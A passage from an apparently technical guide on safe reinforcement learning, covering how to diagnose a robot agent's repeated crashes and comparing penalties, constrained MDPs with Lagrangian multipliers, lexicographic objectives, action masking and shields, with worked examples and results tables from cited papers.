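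The missing information may lie in the agent's past. Allen, Kirtland and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy*, propose a test for this that needs only value estimates. The test compares two estimates of the same value, one based on the next reward and the estimated value of the next observation, and the other on complete returns. They prove that the two estimates agree whenever the current observation contains everything relevant, and almost always differ in a broad class of tasks where the observation leaves something relevant out.

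Suppose the robot passes a red sign one step before a dangerous fork and a green sign one step before a safe one, and gets no reward for that step. The forks still look the same, so the robot always takes the shortcut. The one-step estimate at both signs is 0.9 × 13 = 11.7, but complete returns average 5.4 after a red sign and 18 after a green one. This difference between the estimate and the returns shows that the robot could avoid the crash if it remembered the sign. The fix is to give it memory, for example with a recurrent network.

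Without the signs, the two estimates would agree, because the robot could not work out from its history which fork it had reached. Memory would not help, and the robot would need a better sensor. A gap between the estimates can also come from ordinary estimation errors, so the designer should check that it persists as training continues.

A fault in the input can have the same effect. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 experiment with a Space Invaders agent that could not see its own ship's position. The share of non-experts who identified the flaw rose from 57% to 90% after they saw altered game states that would have changed the agent's choice.

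### Software that automates some of the checks

*Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs* (2021) classified real faults in such programs and introduced DRLinter, which looks for them in a program's structure without running it. Bouchoucha and colleagues started from this classification when they built RLExplorer, which monitors a program during training. RLExplorer recalculates the targets for action values, tracks how exploration changes, and warns when an agent repeats itself or its rewards stop improving.

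RLExplorer diagnosed 10 of 12 faults in programs from Stack Overflow, including a missing terminal state, and added an average of 16% to the running time. In a separate test with 15 developers, those who used it found 3.6 times as many faults as they did by manual debugging. But one of the two faults it missed was a wrong calculation of discounted rewards, which could easily weaken a delayed penalty. The tests used simple tasks, such as balancing a pole, and covered general faults in learning, so the tool does not replace counting catastrophes.

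Coding agents may take over more of this work. Rachum and colleagues plan a benchmark in which a language model repairs reinforcement learning agents that they have deliberately broken. The faults include clipped rewards, a temperature sensor that reads 5°C too high, and a discount factor of 0.3 instead of 0.99. So far they have published only the design.

### When two causes occur together

In one of the Stack Overflow programs, which played Pong, the exploration rate fell too quickly and the network lacked an activation function between some layers. RLExplorer found only the first fault, so a designer who fixed just that one would still have had a faulty agent.

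Two faults can also hide each other. Take version B with γ = 0.99 and a crash probability of 0.008 per step. The safe road is worth 100, and the threshold penalty is 26.3, so the designer chooses 50. The robot stays on the safe road only if the learner's target for a crash is below −26.3. But the code clips rewards to between −2 and 2, and it also fails to set the end-of-episode flag:

| Repair | Target for a crash | Robot's choice |
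|---|---|---|
| None | −2 + 99 = 97 | Shortcut |
| Remove the clipping | −50 + 99 = 49 | Shortcut |
| Set the flag | −2 | Shortcut |
| Both | −50 | Safe road |

Neither repair alone changes the robot's behaviour. A designer who tries them one at a time and undoes each when the crashes continue will wrongly rule out both causes. The designer can avoid this mistake by checking the log from step 2, where the target moves closer to −50 with each repair. The designer should keep any repair that corrects a demonstrable error, then rerun the tests from the beginning.

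### The procedure in brief

| Step | Test | Result that reveals a problem | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Score a scripted crash and a safe run with the training reward and γ | The crash scores higher | Raise the penalty, change γ or remove rewards on the way to the crash |
| 2 | Log processed rewards, end-of-episode flags and targets | The target for a crash is not −P | Correct the flag, clipping or scaling |
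| 3 | Count catastrophes in the training batches | None from the start, or none after early training | Store the crashes, reserve part of each batch for them or add a danger model |
| 4 | Compare predicted action values with measured returns | The prediction for the catastrophic action is too high | Recheck steps 2 and 3, then reduce overestimation |
| 5 | Switch exploration off | Catastrophes stop | Widen the margin or explore less near danger |
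| 6 | Switch learning off and test several frozen copies | Frozen copies are safe, but the learning agent is not | Deploy a tested copy, or keep catastrophes in the data and lower the learning rate |
| 7 | Train a classifier on the agent's exact input, and compare one-step estimates with complete returns | The classifier does no better than chance, or the two estimates keep differing | Add memory if the past contains the missing information, otherwise a better sensor |

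## Constraints and blocked actions in place of a penalty

A penalty puts harm and task reward on the same scale, so a large enough reward can outweigh the harm. A designer can instead record harm as a separate number, the cost, and set a limit d on it. A reinforcement learning task with such a limit is a constrained Markov decision process, or constrained MDP:

maximise the expected return, subject to expected total cost ≤ d

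An exercise in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* compares two policies under a cost limit of 8. The first has a return of 90 and a cost of 12, and the second has a return of 70 and a cost of 5. Ordinary reinforcement learning would select the first because its return is higher, but only the second is within the limit. A designer who instead subtracted a penalty for each unit of cost would have to set it above (90 − 70)/(12 − 5) ≈ 2.9 for the second policy to be selected. That threshold changes whenever the returns change, while the limit stays at 8.

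If a crash has a cost of 1 and ends the episode, the expected cost equals the probability of a crash, but only if costs are not discounted. The same condition applies to the dead-end values of Fatemi and colleagues. Many algorithms, however, discount costs as well as rewards.

### Letting training set the penalty

The Lagrangian method, a common way to solve a constrained MDP, trains the agent on the reward r − λc, where c is the cost of the step. The weight λ, called the multiplier, changes during training. ICLR Blogposts' *Adaptive Reward Penalty in Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives the usual update, with a learning rate η:

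λ ← max(0, λ + η × (measured cost − d))

Suppose the robot may crash on at most 1% of its trips, λ is 20 and η is 100. If it crashes on 5% of the trips in the first batch, the multiplier rises:

20 + 100 × (0.05 − 0.01) = 24

The robot now trains with a penalty of 24 per crash and becomes more careful. If it crashes on only 0.4% of trips in the next batch, the multiplier falls:

24 + 100 × (0.004 − 0.01) = 23.4

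The method therefore searches for a suitable penalty while the agent learns. Finding one by hand is laborious because the right value varies so much between tasks. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports testing fixed multipliers from 0.3 to 1,000 on five tasks. The largest multiplier that kept the return above 75% of its unpenalised level was 1 in one task, 10 in two others and 30 in the remaining two.

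The right multiplier also depends on the algorithm. ICLR Blogposts describes an attempt to reproduce an earlier result with a simulated "cheetah" that had to run without using too much torque. In the original work, a multiplier of 0.1 was enough to ruin the robot's running. In the new version, which used PPO, the robot still ran at 1.0 but stopped moving at 10. A learned multiplier produced a robot that ran within the limit. However, the code printed in the post subtracts λ from the measured cost where it should subtract the limit, d. With that line, the multiplier would drift towards the measured cost and the limit would have no effect, so anyone reusing the code would need to correct it.

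Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that designers should use constraints for any non-negotiable requirement. In one of their tests, a classifier had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. None of the 20 fixed penalties they tried put the average at the target, but 15 of the same 20 values did when used as learning rates for a multiplier. The classifier was 84% accurate at the target, compared with 74% for the closest fixed penalty that met the requirement. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a good penalty, but argue that a poorly chosen penalty changes the problem being solved, whereas a poor learning rate only worsens the solution to the intended problem.

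Another argument for constraints is accountability. Raising a limit from 1% to 2% visibly weakens a safety requirement, whereas lowering a penalty from 24 to 15 may weaken it just as much but looks like routine tuning.

### Why the cost swings around the limit

The multiplier λ depends on the sum of all past violations, so it reacts late. It keeps rising while the cost is above the limit, even if the cost is already falling. λ is therefore at its highest when the cost reaches the limit, and the large penalty pushes the cost well below it. λ then falls until the penalty is too weak, and the cost rises above the limit again.

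*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) treats this as a control engineering problem, since a controller that responds only to accumulated error is known to overshoot. The paper adds two terms to the multiplier λ. One is proportional to the current violation and disappears when the violation does. The other responds to a rising cost, so λ can increase before the cost crosses the limit.

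Later results with this remedy are mixed. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) compares it with the plain method and with active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), which estimates disturbances and compensates for them. The table shows how often the cost exceeded its limit while PPO trained on four simulated driving tasks:

| Task | Plain Lagrangian | PID | ADRC |
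|---|---|---|---|
| CarButton | 90% | 85% | 50% |
| CarCircle | 47% | 53% | 21% |
| RacecarGoal | 81% | 72% | 47% |
| RacecarPush | 58% | 71% | 47% |

PID did better than the plain method on two tasks and worse on the other two, and results varied widely between runs. ADRC had the fewest violations on every task but still exceeded the limit about half the time on three of them. A designer who uses any of these methods on a physical robot should expect many violations during training.

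The starting value of λ matters too. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) notes that the agent may violate the constraint while λ is too small, and may learn slowly if λ starts too large.

Rare catastrophes make the multiplier λ noisy. Suppose the limit is one crash per 1,000 trips, each batch has 100 trips, and η is 1,000. A robot that crashes at exactly the permitted rate has no crash in about 90% of batches. Each of those batches lowers λ by 1, and a batch with one crash raises it by 9, so λ keeps drifting down and jumping up even though the robot meets the limit. With a limit of one crash in a million trips, training would need millions of trips just to measure whether the robot met it.

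### A risk limit that no fixed penalty can enforce

For some constraints, no penalty has the same effect. Massiani and colleagues show this with an agent that has two actions. The safe action earns a reward of 0, and the risky one earns 1 but leads to failure. The discount factor is 0.1, and the constraint limits the discounted risk of failure to at most 0.01.

Let θ be the probability that the agent takes the risky action, and suppose it chooses only once. The reward and the failure both come one step after the choice, so the expected return and the discounted risk are both 0.1θ. The limit is therefore

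0.1θ ≤ 0.01

and the best permitted policy takes the risky action 10% of the time.

A penalty P arrives one step later still, so it counts for 0.1² of its size. With the penalty included, the expected return is

0.1θ − 0.01θP = 0.1θ(1 − 0.1P)

The agent does best to take the risky action every time if P is below 10, and never to take it if P is above 10. At exactly 10, the expression is 0 for every θ, so a policy that always fails scores the same as one that never fails and one that fails 10% of the time. The right policy is then optimal, but a learner has no reason to prefer it to the others.

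If the agent faced the choice again after every safe action, the permitted probability would be about 9.1% instead of 10%, but all policies would still score equally at P = 10.

Version B works the same way. Suppose a crash resets the robot, the chance of a crash is 0.001 per step on the shortcut, and the designer allows one crash per 5,000 steps. The robot should spend a fifth of its time on the shortcut, but no fixed penalty makes it do so. Its behaviour switches abruptly at the threshold penalty, which is 1,000 without discounting.

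This is a second reason for the Lagrangian method to oscillate. As the multiplier moves back and forth across 1,000, the best policy switches between always and never taking the shortcut. The crash rate averaged over training may be right even if the final policy takes the shortcut on every step.

Designers may not want a robot that takes risks at random, but if they insist on a deterministic policy, a fixed penalty can miss the best one. Suppose the robot can choose between three routes:

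| Route | Return | Crash risk |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 100 | 5% |
| Middle | 55 | 1% |
| Safe | 50 | 0% |

If the limit is 1%, the middle route is the best single choice, but no penalty P selects it. The fast route has the highest penalised return when P is below 1,000, and the safe route does when P is above 1,000. At P = 1,000, those two are both worth 50 and the middle route is worth 45. Ramirez and colleagues prove the same for a simple problem with a continuous range of choices, where every fixed penalty leads to one extreme or the other. The plain Lagrangian method does not converge to the right answer in that problem either, but a version with damped updates, similar to the PID remedy, found it at every limit tested.

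The difficulty disappears when the limit is zero. In the two-action example, the best policy then never takes the risky action, and any penalty above 10 produces that policy. Massiani and colleagues explain that a zero-risk limit amounts to removing every action that leaves the viability kernel. The remaining task is an ordinary one with a deterministic optimal policy, which is why their theorem can guarantee that a finite penalty is enough.

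With d = 0, the Lagrangian method becomes a search for that penalty, because the multiplier rises after every crash and never falls. Some crashes happen only because the agent is still unskilled, so the multiplier can end up far above the threshold. If no policy can avoid all crashes, the multiplier grows without limit. Ramirez and colleagues regard this growth as a useful warning that the constraint may be impossible to satisfy.

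### Whether one reward is enough

The failure of penalties in these examples is relevant to an older dispute over Sutton's reward hypothesis, which says that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single reward. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) cite a paper on each side. Silver and colleagues defended the hypothesis in *Reward Is Enough* (2021). Vamplew and colleagues replied in *Scalar Reward Is Not Enough* (2022) that a single reward can encourage unsafe behaviour when safety is critical.

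In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), Abel, Dabney and colleagues studied three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of sequences of states and actions. They proved that each kind includes tasks that cannot be expressed by a reward that depends only on the current step.

One of their examples has two states and two actions, and the agent must choose a different action in each state. Suppose the agent passes through both states whatever it does. Let the first action contribute f₁ to the return in the first state and g₁ in the second, and let the other action contribute f₂ and g₂. The acceptable policies are then worth f₁ + g₂ and f₂ + g₁, while the unacceptable ones are worth f₁ + g₁ and f₂ + g₂. Each pair sums to f₁ + f₂ + g₁ + g₂, so the acceptable policies cannot both be worth more than the unacceptable ones.

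The simple task "always move in the same direction" on a grid also has no suitable reward if the state is only the agent's position. Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, and in nearly every setting they tried, some of the sets had no suitable reward. Their algorithms can find a reward for a given task and environment, or show that none exists, in a reasonable time.

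A defender of the hypothesis can reply that these examples leave relevant information out of the state. If the state included the agent's previous direction, a reward could favour moving the same way again. A crash doesn't raise this problem, because it is an event in the environment that a reward function can penalize directly. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out using a penalty to prevent crashes.

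Another of their results is that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments without having one reward that works in all of them. A penalty that works in one simulator may therefore fail in another, as version B's threshold showed when a crash began to reset the robot.

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) goes beyond single counterexamples and derives conditions under which a single reward is enough for three kinds of task: those with several objectives, those that involve attitudes to risk, and those that depend on what an agent could do as well as what it does.

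### Ranking safety ahead of everything else

Shakerinava and colleagues identify a safety preference that no single reward can represent. Under their "Safety First" axiom, any gamble with a chance of catastrophe, however small, is worse than any gamble with no such chance.

No finite penalty satisfies this axiom, because the agent will still accept some rate of crashes in exchange for reward, as version B showed.

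The alternative is a lexicographic objective, which works like alphabetical order. The agent first compares actions by the probability of avoiding catastrophe, and considers task reward only when those probabilities are equal. It therefore chooses a safe path with little reward over a dangerous one with much more.

Shakerinava and colleagues prove that in finite environments with discounting, a lexicographic agent always has a deterministic policy that is optimal from every starting state. A constrained MDP may have no such policy. Suppose the limit is a 1% crash risk over all trips. If half of the trips begin on a road with no danger and the other half begin at the dangerous fork, the robot can take a 2% risk at the fork. If every trip begins at the fork, it can take only a 1% risk, so its best behaviour there depends on how many trips begin on the safe road.

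According to Shakerinava and colleagues, Skalse and colleagues (2022) developed a family of algorithms for lexicographic objectives, proved that the algorithms converge and tested them on benchmarks.

Even when safety has strict priority over the task, a single reward can be enough in a finite environment that the designer knows, as Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge. A penalty can put safety first if, like the one in *ROSARL*, it is large enough to outweigh any gain in task reward even at the smallest difference in crash risk between policies. The objection to a single reward is strongest when the designer does not know the environment in advance, or when the smallest difference in crash risk is so small that the penalty would be too large to train with.

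Designers may also not want to give safety strict priority. A lexicographic robot would give up any amount of reward to reduce its crash risk from one in a billion to one in two billion. If every journey carries some risk and staying parked carries none, the robot will stay parked. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that lexicographic objectives suit only cases where no trade-off with safety is acceptable, and that such cases may be uncommon.

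Learned probability estimates are almost never exactly equal, so a strictly lexicographic agent would choose every action based on meaningless differences in its safety estimates and ignore the task. The designer has to treat small differences as ties, but a tolerance of 0.1% lets the agent accept up to 0.1% more risk for any gain in reward, however small.

### Removing an action instead of pricing it

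Penalties and constraints both make safety part of the training objective, so an update that improves safety can worsen task performance, and vice versa. *FAITH* (2026) distinguishes them from methods that enforce safety on the action the agent carries out. Blocking an action avoids the conflict between safety and task performance, because the agent cannot take that action however much reward it would bring.

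Action masking removes forbidden actions from a fixed list before the agent chooses. If a policy gives the shortcut a probability of 50% and two other roads 30% and 20%, masking the shortcut changes these to 0%, 60% and 40%. A Q-learning agent must apply the mask both when it chooses an action and when it takes the maximum over next actions in the Bellman equation. Otherwise it may base a state's value on a forbidden action it can never take.

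A shield checks the action after the agent has chosen it and replaces it if it is unsafe. With continuous controls, such as steering, a shield usually looks for the closest safe action. Some shields use a function h that is positive in the safe region and falls to zero at its boundary. An exercise in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* uses the condition

h(next state) ≥ (1 − η) × h(current state)

If h is now 0.5 and η is 0.2, h must be at least 0.4 in the next state. The agent may approach the boundary, but each step can use up at most a fifth of the remaining margin.

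In version A, the mask or shield has to block the shortcut at the fork. A shield that checks only one step ahead would not detect the crash until the end of the shortcut, when the robot has no safe action left. The designer therefore has to know which states are irrecoverable, or have a way to find out before the robot enters one.

Yun and colleagues do this with their backup policy. At each step, their method simulates how that policy would return the vehicle to its safe region, and allows only actions that keep such a return possible. The designer needs an exact model, a region proven safe and a starting state from which the backup works, but does not have to map every safe state. The guarantee holds however badly the agent has learned its task, but no longer applies if the model is wrong.

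When a robot trains with a shield, its value estimates should use the action it carried out rather than the one it chose. Suppose the robot chooses the shortcut, the shield sends it down the safe road, and the code stores the result under "shortcut". The robot then learns that choosing the shortcut is worth 10, the same as the safe road, so training does not discourage that choice.

An agent trained with a shield may come to depend on it. When Yun and colleagues removed the shield from a trained quadrotor, the share of safe episodes fell from 100% to 0%. When they added the shield only after training, every episode was safe, but tracking errors were 41–45% larger than when the agent had trained with it. A designer who plans to use a shield should therefore train the agent with it and keep it in place afterward.

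### How penalties, constraints and shields compare

On the same two tasks, Yun and colleagues compared fixed penalties with SAC-Lagrangian and with CPO (Constrained Policy Optimization), which tries to keep every update to the policy within the cost limit. They trained each method ten times and tested every policy for 1,000 episodes:

| Method | Vehicle: safe episodes | Vehicle: sideways error | Quadrotor: safe episodes | Quadrotor: position error |
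|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low penalty | 1.8% | 0.53 m | 47.3% | 1.00 m |
| High penalty | 100% | 1.11 m | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 30.0% | 0.52 m | 58.6% | 1.94 m |
| CPO | 64.2% | 2.51 m | 70.0% | 10.62 m |
| Shield with learned backup | 100% | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m |

The high penalty was much safer than either constrained method. In theory, a large enough penalty is sufficient here because the vehicles moved predictably and could stay in the safe area throughout. The constrained methods limit an average cost, but this comparison counted an episode as unsafe after a single violation. SAC-Lagrangian also varied greatly between runs. Better tuning might have helped it, so the table does not show that fixed penalties are generally safer. In *ROSARL*'s experiments, though, the estimated penalty also led to fewer crashes than two constrained methods.

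A limit on the average can hide very bad episodes. *Saute RL* (2022) describes a method that adds the agent's remaining safety budget to its state, so that the agent can see how much more cost it may incur. These are the costs during training on a simulated car task:

| Method | Average safety cost | Cost exceeded in 10% of episodes | Cost exceeded in 1% of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 19.9 | 52 | 68 |
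| TRPO-Lagrangian | 16.7 | 51 | 64 |
| PID-Lagrangian | 13.7 | 48 | 83 |
| Lagrangian with CVaR | 1.0 | 0 | 39 |
| Sauté | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

PID had a lower average cost than TRPO-Lagrangian, but its worst 1% of episodes were worse. The CVaR method still had a few high-cost episodes, even though it gives extra weight to bad outcomes. The last two columns matter more than the first for a designer who is concerned about single catastrophes.

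*Learning When to Act* (2026) compares a Lagrangian penalty with a hard override. Its agents chose how long to wait before taking the next measurement of a system such as a pendulum or a quadrotor. Longer waits reduce communication but increase the danger. The agent with the override had no serious violations, by construction. The Lagrangian agent's serious violation rate on the quadrotor was 35% at its best checkpoint and 59% at the end of training. Its waits were also 21–52% shorter across three tasks. The override therefore improved both safety and performance here, probably because an agent with a reliable safeguard does not need to be cautious everywhere.

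### Learning about a catastrophe without causing one

Without prior knowledge, an agent can't learn from a penalty or a constraint that an action is catastrophic until it has taken that action. Suppose a robot has never taken a shortcut. In one possible world the shortcut is safe and gives a reward of 2 per step forever, and in another it leads to a crash. The robot has the same data in both worlds, so it must behave the same way in both. It must either try the shortcut at some point and crash in the second world, or never try it and give up the extra reward in the first. A larger penalty or a stricter limit doesn't help the robot distinguish the two worlds, because the robot receives a penalty or a cost only after the crash.

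To avoid the first crash without refusing every unfamiliar action, the agent needs information from elsewhere, such as a model, a simulator, recorded accidents or a person who can intervene. It can also rely on an assumption about how dangers resemble one another. In *Safe Policy Optimization with Local Generalized Linear Function Approximations* (2021), an agent had to reach a goal without entering hazards. It predicted danger from distance-sensor readings, assuming a particular mathematical relationship between the two. It took no unsafe actions during the experiment, while CPO and two Lagrangian methods made mistakes as they learned. Its safety depended on that assumption, and it would have mistaken a hazard that its sensors could not detect for open ground.
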